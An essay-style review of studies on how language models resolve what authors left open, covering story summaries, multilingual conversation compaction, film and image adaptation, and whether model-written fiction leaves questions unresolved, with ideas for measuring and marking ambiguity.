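In an amateur story from an online forum, strange figures abduct someone, and a model's summary called them aliens. Many readers accept that, while others object that the author never wrote that they were aliens. Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025) use such cases in *Is the Top Still Spinning?* to argue that graders shouldn't have to call every sentence of a summary either faithful or unfaithful.

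Subbiah and colleagues studied 96 summaries that models wrote of 32 stories, and found four reasons why people disagreed about a sentence. Three are ambiguities that the summarizer introduces by choosing a word that doesn't quite match the author's, assuming a minor detail, or skipping a cause. In the fourth, the summarizer spells out something the author deliberately left ambiguous or only implied. This was the rarest, so they conclude that most of the ambiguity was unintentional and came from the summarizers.

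The count probably understates how often the summaries filled gaps, because a summarizer who assumes a minor detail also fills a gap, unless the story implies that detail. The rarest type includes both gaps and details the story implies, which a summarizer can state without inventing anything.

The Ambiguity Rewrite Metric, or ARM, measures ambiguity in a story's summary by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet try to remove it. The model receives the story and one sentence of the summary, and either rewrites the sentence to fix any problems or repeats it unchanged. ARM counts a rewritten sentence as ambiguous, and the number of words changed roughly measures how much was wrong. For example, turning "Aliens took her" into "Strange figures took her" replaces one word and adds another, which counts as two changes. The model can also explain its changes, and the number of separate points in the explanation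 is another measure.

In a test of the rewrites, three people read a story and its summary, with either the original sentence or the new one, and judged whether the sentence was faithful. All three gave the same answer for 36% of the original sentences and 57% of the rewritten ones. At least two called the sentence faithful in 20% of cases before rewriting and 89% after.

Agreement on the originals was so low because this test covered only sentences that Claude had changed. In another test, on ordinary sentences from the models' summaries, all three judges agreed 73% of the time. The percentages seem to come from only 44 original sentences and 47 rewritten ones, so the gain of 21 points is a rough estimate. When graduate students summarized 15 of the stories, all three judges agreed on 76% of the sentences, which isn't significantly different from the models' 73%.

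ARM is only moderately good at finding ambiguous sentences. The share of ambiguous sentences it flagged and the share of clear ones it did not flag average 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Judges can also agree that a summary is faithful when it fails to convey an omission. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that a summary of *Inception* could report that the top wobbles and that the audience doesn't see whether it falls. Judges would agree just as readily that "Cobb spins the top" is faithful, but someone who read only that sentence wouldn't know that the film leaves its ending open.

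### What the writers noticed

In an earlier study, *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), nine writers judged summaries of 25 of their own unpublished stories, so they knew exactly what they had left open. The summaries came from GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, all long out of date. The writers gave full marks for faithfulness to 44% of GPT-4's summaries, 30% of Claude's and 8% of Llama's.

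All three models did worse on stories with unreliable narrators. One such narrator claims to want a "small, normal life" and thinks a girl he has met is just like him, although he adds that she loves travelling. GPT-4's summary stated as fact that both want a simple life. Readers of the story have only his word for this and some reason to doubt it, but the summary leaves out the narrator's voice, which would have made its readers suspicious.

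The writers also objected to vagueness, marking 64 passages as important but vaguely described. A model therefore has to be definite about what the story settles and specify what it leaves open, because it can't solve the problem by being less definite about everything.

The study also gives some evidence for the objection's fourth premise, that readers of a filled-in version can't tell what the author left open. Claude gave full marks for faithfulness to 85% of the summaries, whereas the writers gave full marks to 27%. If a model that can consult the story misses most of the faults, a reader with only the summary is unlikely to find them. Writers may be stricter than other readers, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

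Evidence about later models is less direct. *Attention Flows* (2026) compares summaries of 150 novels by nine newer models with the summaries on Wikipedia, but Wikipedia's editors may fill gaps too. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models responded to accounts of ambiguous behaviour by friends, colleagues and teachers, and only 9 of 72 responses left the meaning open. The people in these accounts wanted an interpretation or advice, which gave the models more reason to choose one meaning than a summary would.

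Graders may also accept a filled gap. The instructions in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) allow a summary of a novel to include reasonable conclusions from the text. This rule is right for implicit truths, but a lenient grader could also use it to accept the aliens.

### Gaps that the author never left

Summaries can also open a question that the original answered. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for plot holes in 200 fairy tales and in models' summaries of them. Claude flagged a plot hole in 31% of the original tales and in 45% of the summaries by GPT-4o, which had the lowest rate of the summarizing models tested.

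In one tale, a dragon is in a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. A summary left out the brothers, so the dragon is asleep and then chasing the prince. Ahuja and colleagues call this a clear contradiction, but a reader can easily suppose that the dragon woke up. The reader can't tell who woke him, however, and may think the author meant to leave that a mystery, even though the original tale includes the answer.

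Modern retellings did worse. The detector flagged plot holes in 14% of another set of originals, compared with 27% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's retellings and 53% of GPT-4o-mini's. Sometimes a model moved a talking horse to the present day, and no character found it odd.

The exact rates are doubtful because the detector made mistakes. It classified 74% of short test stories and 60% of longer ones correctly, and models in these tests sometimes mistook ordinary fairy-tale magic for an error. Some of the 31% must be false alarms. The increase is still informative if false alarms were about as common in the summaries, but nobody checked this.

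### Summaries from memory

A model can summarize a famous book without being given the text. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 25 classics from the full text and from memory. For each book, they produced five summaries of each kind and had the same two models judge all 25 pairings. A pairing scored −1 if the summary from the text was more complete and 1 if the summary from memory was, so a book's score could range from −25 to 25.

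Having the text usually helped, and many books scored below −20. But Gemini's summaries of *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* scored 19 to 25 points higher when written from memory, partly because some of its summaries of Dante from the text were incomplete. Summaries of *Ulysses* also tended to score higher from memory.

The judges had to prefer the more complete summary, so a model could do better by filling a gap. The usual text of *Hamlet*, for example, never makes clear whether Gertrude knew that Claudius had murdered her first husband. A summary that answers this contains more information than one that doesn't. The researchers also told the models to leave out literary analysis, which could reasonably be taken to cover remarks about what Shakespeare left unsettled.

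A model summarizing *Hamlet* from memory may repeat a critic's answer to whether Gertrude knew about the murder, or take one from the 1603 edition, in which she swears that she didn't. Completeness scores can't show how often such answers get into summaries.

### Notes that replace the original

Conversational assistants often condense old messages into short notes and then delete the messages, which is called *compaction*. The assistant then depends on its own summary. Miao, Zhu and Jiang (2026), in *Provenance Loss and Repair in Multilingual Compaction*, tested compaction with English messages and notes in other languages. If a customer called Taylor Lin writes "I was exhausted", the English doesn't indicate Taylor's gender, but a Spanish note will normally have *agotado* for a man or *agotada* for a woman.

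When the message left such a detail open, 52.5% of the notes gave a definite answer. The rate was 74% for gender and 78% for whether a brother was older or younger, which Mandarin normally distinguishes. It was only 5% for whether a relative was on the mother's or the father's side, because the models usually found a general word. In Japanese, where polite forms can show seniority but don't have to, 14.5% of the notes showed it. So compaction can settle an open question, but these results mostly concern details that grammar requires. They don't show that an assistant would settle an undecided date in an English note.

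The notes didn't show whether *agotada* came from the customer or from Spanish grammar, and the models that later read them mostly treated it as grammar. When the models could answer "not stated", they seldom added details the customer had left out, but they recovered only 34% of the details customers had given, compared with 90% when they could see the message. When they wrote an email to a colleague instead, they added a detail that nobody had given in 2.7% to 24.3% of cases, depending on the model.

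### What a camera has to show

Film audiences similarly have to judge which details come from the book. A film director, like a theatre company, has to cast somebody, and viewers don't conclude that Jane Austen gave Elizabeth Bennet the actress's nose. The fourth premise is therefore weak for details that every film must supply. But a viewer who attributes a heroine's age to casting will be wrong if the novelist stated it, just as the models were wrong to ignore *agotada* when the customer really was a woman.

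The premise is stronger for details that the director could have left out. Justin Kurzel's film of *Macbeth* (2015) opens with the Macbeths at the funeral of a small child. Shakespeare wrote no such scene, and Kurzel didn't need one, since a film can leave the child out as easily as a play can. The funeral makes grief part of the couple's ambition and gives the actors something to play. It also settles what became of the baby that Lady Macbeth nursed, which Shakespeare left open, as did the writer who invented a dead son for schoolchildren. People who know the play will recognize the funeral as Kurzel's idea, but those who know only the film have no reason to wonder about the baby.

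In *The Turn of the Screw*, readers have only the governess's word that she sees ghosts. When Jack Clayton adapted the story as *The Innocents* (1961), he had to decide what to put on screen. If he showed the ghosts, the audience would see them too, and if he showed an empty room, the governess would look mad. He showed them, but usually after a shot of her face, so the audience may be seeing only what she imagines.

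Clayton also changed the evidence for the ghosts. In the film, the governess finds the dead valet's picture in the attic before she sees his face at a window and describes him, so her description is weaker evidence than it is in the book. But she also finds a tear on the desk where the other ghost had sat weeping, which a hallucination shouldn't leave. Clayton had to alter James's story to keep its main question open, and a film that followed the book more closely might have settled it by accident.

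Illustrators can avoid showing something by choosing a different moment or angle. In 1915 Kafka begged his publisher not to let an artist draw the insect on the cover of *Metamorphosis*, even from a distance. He suggested showing Gregor's family in a lighted room, with a door open onto darkness. An illustrated book also does less harm than a film because a reader can check the text to see whether the author described the face in the picture.

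Image generators fill in such details by default. For scenes from the Bible, *Seeing The Words* (2025) reports that they mostly drew people who looked between 20 and 30, though software estimated the ages. *Illustrating Classic Brazilian Books using a Text-To-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) describes a tendency to draw characters as white. In *Beyond Content* (2025), the grammatical gender of a noun in the prompt influenced whether the generators drew men or women. This could mislead an illustrator working in Italian, where the word for a sentry is feminine even if the sentry is a man.

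Removing the bias would still leave each reader with one definite face, as with gender in translation. Offering several faces would at least show readers that the author hadn't chosen one.

### Marking what was left open

The shortest way to mark a gap in a summary is often to name the source of a claim. GPT-4 could have added two words to say that the narrator *thinks* the girl wants a simple life. Keeping the author's phrase, such as "strange figures", also avoids inventing anything, though readers may think the summarizer is being vague.

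If an omission matters, the summarizer has to mention it. A short sentence is enough, such as "Shakespeare never reveals what became of Lady Macbeth's child." A summary can't list every gap in *Macbeth*, but it could end with a line headed "Left open" that covers the two or three that readers are most likely to wonder about or get wrong.

Du and colleagues and Belem and colleagues both found that instructing a model to preserve uncertainty prevented only some of the distortion. A grader can check a summary with questions like those in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026), which include whether the summary presents the source's tentative claims as certain. For stories, the grader also needs to check whether the summary answers any question that the author left open without using a hedge.

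Miao and colleagues tried a more compact mark. They told the model writing the note to use a double form, such as *agotado/a*, for anything the customer hadn't stated, and told the model reading the note to treat single forms as facts. They also added an automatic check for unsupported single forms. With the largest Gemma model, the share of stated details that the reading model recovered rose from 24% to 85%, and its answers to questions never presented an unstated detail as fact.

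The smallest model tested often failed to use the double form, and the check missed some of these errors. Because the reader now relied on single forms, it asserted unstated details in 27% of cases, up from 2.3%. A "Left open" line carries the same risk, since readers will assume the author settled any question the summarizer failed to list.

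## Whether stories written by models leave anything open

A model that summarizes or translates a story works from a text that someone else left open. When it writes its own story, it has no source to misreport and can leave anything open. If models still settle most questions in their own stories, then some of the gap-filling in their summaries is probably a general tendency, and not just a result of limited space.

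The habit wouldn't by itself be an example of what the objection describes. A model that invents a widow and then explains how her husband died hasn't erased an omission, because no earlier text left his death open. Readers can learn from an omission that nobody planned, so it also doesn't matter here whether a model can mean anything by one. Four studies from 2026 measure things related to informative omissions, but none counts the omissions themselves.

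### The next sentence

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) measured how surprising stories are from one sentence to the next. The human stories came from *The New Yorker* and from workshops for skilled writers. Sui gave a model the beginning of a story and had it write the next sentence, at the same length as the author's. The same model then assigned a probability to every word in both sentences. The *surprisal* of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a word with probability 1 scores 0 and an unlikely word scores high. Depending on the model, the author's sentences typically had 2 to 4 times the surprisal of the model's own.

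Part of this difference comes from the method, because a model writes by picking words to which it assigns a high probability. Suppose one man always orders tea and another always orders coffee. They are equally predictable, but each would be surprised by the other's order. Similarly, a model may predict authors' sentences badly even if human readers find them predictable.

Sui therefore relies mainly on *pointwise mutual information*, which measures how much the story so far raises the probability of the next sentence:

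log P(sentence | story so far) − log P(sentence)

If a sentence has one chance in a billion on its own and one in a million after the story so far, the story has made it a thousand times more likely. With every model, the story so far helped predict the model's sentences more than it helped predict the author's. The subtraction doesn't remove all of the model's advantage, since the model generated its sentence to be likely after that particular story. Sui also had a separate model do the scoring and reports that this check supported the design.

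Developers train a *base model* to predict ordinary text, then use *instruction tuning* to train it to respond to requests in the way people want. For the smallest Gemma model, the *New Yorker* sentences were 2.2 times as surprising as the model's own before tuning and 3.9 times as surprising after. The ratio also rose in the OLMo and Qwen families but hardly changed for Llama and Mistral. So tuning often makes a model's sentences more predictable to the model itself. On the better measure, which Sui prefers, tuning widened the difference for every OLMo model but narrowed it for Qwen and for the same Gemma model.

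News reports are a useful comparison because they aren't supposed to leave readers wondering. In a separate test of eight tuned models, human sentences were 3.3 times as surprising as the models' in news and 3.1 times in fiction. If surprise measured openness, reporters would be leaving at least as much open as novelists. On the second measure, however, the difference was larger in fiction.

### Explaining the theme

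In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compared whole stories. They had one model write a prompt based on each of 10,272 published short stories, then had five other models write stories from the prompts. Gemini 3 Flash answered 304 questions about every story, such as whether its narrator comments on the themes. Two people checked 240 of the answers, and each agreed with Gemini at least as well as with the other.

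Narrators explicitly commented on the theme in 77% of the models' stories and 52% of the human ones. The models' characters also debated philosophy more often (59% to 34%). The models' stories more often ended with somebody coming to understand or accept something (47% to 27%), and less often treated the main character's choices as morally mixed (38% to 59%). Russell and colleagues add that human writers are more comfortable with ambiguous endings, but they don't give a percentage. Among the models, GPT-5.4 tended to leave reconciliations partial or ambiguous, while Gemini 3 Flash wrote the tidiest endings.

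A narrator who explains the theme doesn't necessarily fill a gap. If the widow's story ends with the remark that grief is the price of love, readers still don't know how her husband died. The remark does more to remove Iser's blanks, because it makes a connection that readers would otherwise make themselves. About half of the human narrators also explain the theme, so this is hardly a sure sign of a bad story.

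Models name their characters' emotions less often than human writers do, but this leaves little open. Human writers mostly named emotions outright in 29% of their stories, and models did so in only 8% of theirs. The models usually described the body instead, with a tightening chest or a cold sweat. A reader who sees a character in a cold sweat in a dark cellar knows that the character is afraid, so the fear is an implicit truth of the story.

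Russell and colleagues also had Gemini edit 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, purple prose and redundant exposition. A program that uses narrative features to tell human stories from model-written ones did almost as well on the edited stories as on the originals. So cutting a few explanatory sentences doesn't seem to change how a story is built.

### A hundred endings

In a second study, *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a measure called 100-Endings to assess how hard it is to guess a story's ending.

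1. A model reads the first tenth of a story and writes 100 possible endings, each without seeing the others.
2. A second model compares each ending with the rest of the real story. The events have to overlap, so a similar theme isn't enough.
3. The score at that point is the share of endings that don't match. If 85 of the 100 are wrong, it is 0.85.
4. The models repeat this after each further sentence until 99% of the story is over, and the average of these scores is the story's score.

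In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", a married man walks a woman home and goes up to see her apartment. Even 91% of the way through the story, 45 of the 100 endings were wrong. In one of the wrong endings he pulls her towards him, while in one that counted as right he only touches the curtain.

Sui and colleagues also scored stories with EQ-Bench, a popular benchmark in which Claude Sonnet 4 marks creative writing on 22 criteria.

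| Stories | 100-Endings, whole story | 100-Endings, last fifth | EQ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 | 78.6 |
| Writing workshops | 0.693 | 0.311 | 60.9 |
| StoryStar, an amateur site | 0.656 | 0.375 | 45.8 |
| Ten leading models | 0.630 | 0.215 | 81.9 |

EQ-Bench ranks the models' stories first, but they come last on 100-Endings. On 100-Endings, the difference is widest near the end of a story, where about four in five guesses about a model's story are right. Sui and colleagues think it implausible that a model's first draft is better than edited *New Yorker* fiction, and point out that none of EQ-Bench's 22 criteria directly covers tension.

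That is a reasonable complaint about EQ-Bench, but a measure isn't right just because it ranks *The New Yorker* first. For a more direct check, five readers rated six generated stories for tension. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the measure's scores, which could easily be chance with so few stories.

Model judges don't always prefer models' stories. In *SAGE*, Wang and Zhou (2026) used GPT-5-mini to score stories on their treatment of culture, emotion and philosophy. Literary classics averaged 4.02 out of 5, pulp magazine stories 3.85 and models' stories 2.83. The criteria may explain the reversal, but so may the choice of models. The 20 generated stories came from versions of Mistral, Gemma and Llama, not from the leaders on EQ-Bench.

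### Characters with an unsettled fate

Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER in the Machine*, come closest to studying gaps. They classified the main characters of 200 stories from a Reddit forum and 4,400 written by models. A character is *closed* if the story settles every question about him by the end, and *open* if it leaves something important about his fate, choices or significance unresolved. Most of the human writers' characters were open, and most of the models' were closed.

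The same study found little difference between human writers and models in how mysterious their characters were. Both overwhelmingly wrote main characters whose thoughts and motives are clear to the reader. Even the models' thrillers seldom had a main character who was hard to read. However, the human writers more often left open how things turned out for a character.

These writers were amateurs, so an editor's taste for open endings doesn't explain the result. But amateurs may leave a character's fate unsettled because they are planning a sequel or couldn't think of an ending. Another model did the classifying, and even the experts who labelled the test stories agreed only moderately.

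Brei and colleagues also gave the models each prompt several times. Only 3% of the prompts produced the same answer on closure every time. Models can evidently write both open and closed endings, so closure looks like a tendency rather than a limit on their ability.

### Surprise without openness

A story can be unpredictable without leaving anything open. A detective story whose murderer nobody could have guessed will score well on 100-Endings until the last chapter, which answers every question. Conversely, a model might guess early in *The Turn of the Screw* that Miles will die in the governess's arms. That would give the story a low score, but readers would still not know whether she saw ghosts.

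Sui and colleagues consider unpredictability necessary for tension but not sufficient, since an incoherent story is also hard to predict. James's story shows that openness doesn't require it. A character's unsettled fate is better evidence of a gap, but that gap may be no more informative than the omission of Lady Macbeth's eye colour. To find out, researchers would have to ask readers what they made of the gap.

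The choice of human writers also affects the comparison. *The New Yorker* publishes very few of the stories it receives. On the whole-story measure, its stories score 0.135 above the models' and 0.109 above those on the amateur site, so its lead over the amateurs is about four fifths as large as its lead over the models. GPT-5.2 scored 0.694 on its own, within 0.001 of the workshop writers. Sui's first study counts those writers as professionals, and the second counts them as amateurs. Scores for the last fifth of the story are stronger evidence of a difference between people and models, because even the amateurs score well above the models there.

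### What the prompts asked for

Some of the tidiness may come from the prompts. Russell and colleagues used prompts designed to convey each story's essence, theme and style. In their sample prompt, a bone specialist helps the police with a case that will permanently change how she sees the living and the dead. A model that ends the story with her reflecting on this change is following the prompt. The human author had no such prompt. Brei and colleagues asked their models for "a complete short story", and a model could reasonably take "complete" to mean that nothing should be left unresolved.

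Better instructions do help. Sui and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 analyse a reference story, often a classic or one from *The New Yorker*, and then plan what each scene of its own story would reveal or withhold. Its average score rose from 0.606 to 0.749, close to *The New Yorker*'s. Its score for the last fifth of the story rose from 0.137 to 0.340, still far below *The New Yorker*'s 0.607. The model could keep readers uncertain for most of the story, but it still gave the ending away early.

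Further training may help too. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Tuhin Chakrabarty and others trained models on the works of particular writers. Judges with master's-level training in creative writing, who didn't know which texts were which, found that the models could imitate those writers in short passages. This counts against the idea that flat prose is inevitable. But imitating a style doesn't show that a model leaves more open, because it could write sentences like Updike's and still have the man explain why he touched the curtain.

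The results may also be out of date.

| Study | Models that wrote the stories |
|---|---|
| Sui | OLMo 2 and 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3, Phi-4, Mistral Small and Gemma 3, none larger than 32 billion parameters |
| Russell and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 |
| Sui and colleagues | Ten leaders on EQ-Bench, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 in the planning test |
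| Brei and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama, Phi-3 and Mistral |

The second and third studies used strong models from late 2025 and early 2026, and the other two used small or old ones. None of the models named here is as recent as Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which Foster and colleagues tested. Newer models may have lost the habit or have it more strongly.

### Whether judges teach models to explain

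Developers tune models partly by having people or other models compare several responses, then training the model towards the winners. A judge with only a slight preference for clear endings could have a large effect. Suppose a model leaves half of its endings open, and the judge picks the best of four drafts for each prompt. If the drafts are otherwise equally good and the judge uses clarity to break the tie, an open ending wins only when all four drafts have one, which happens one time in 16. Only about 6% of the examples used for training would then have open endings.

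Fabula, a writing tool from Google DeepMind, uses a similar selection step when it plans stories. Its more advanced planners produce several candidates, and a model acting as an expert editor chooses one. One part of the planning lists the story's crucial uncertainties and gives each a concrete answer before detailed work on the scenes begins. A writer can still keep those answers from the reader, and Fabula plans for suspense and characters' secrets. But its stated goals include closure, and leaving a question unanswered at the end is not among them. Mirowski and colleagues concede that their model of how readers follow a story suits popular storytelling better than contemporary theatre.

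Sui's comparison of base and tuned models gives the idea some support, though tuning usually also includes examples for the model to imitate, which could have the same effect as the judging. The EQ-Bench scores are evidence against a strong version of it. When the three models in the planning test wrote less predictable stories, one score rose by 3 points and the other two fell by 1 and 3, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Predictability seems not to have affected the judge's scores. A habit may persist simply because the scoring doesn't discourage it, much as a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" doesn't encourage a model to say it.

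None of these studies directly tested whether judging teaches models to explain. Researchers could take stories with open endings, add a paragraph to each explaining what happened, and see whether judges prefer the longer versions. They could then train two copies of one model, one on an ordinary judge's verdicts and the other on those of a judge told to value openness, and count the questions each copy leaves open. The second judge would have to distinguish questions that the story gives readers a reason to ask from questions that the model dropped, because otherwise the model could score well by stopping before the story was finished.
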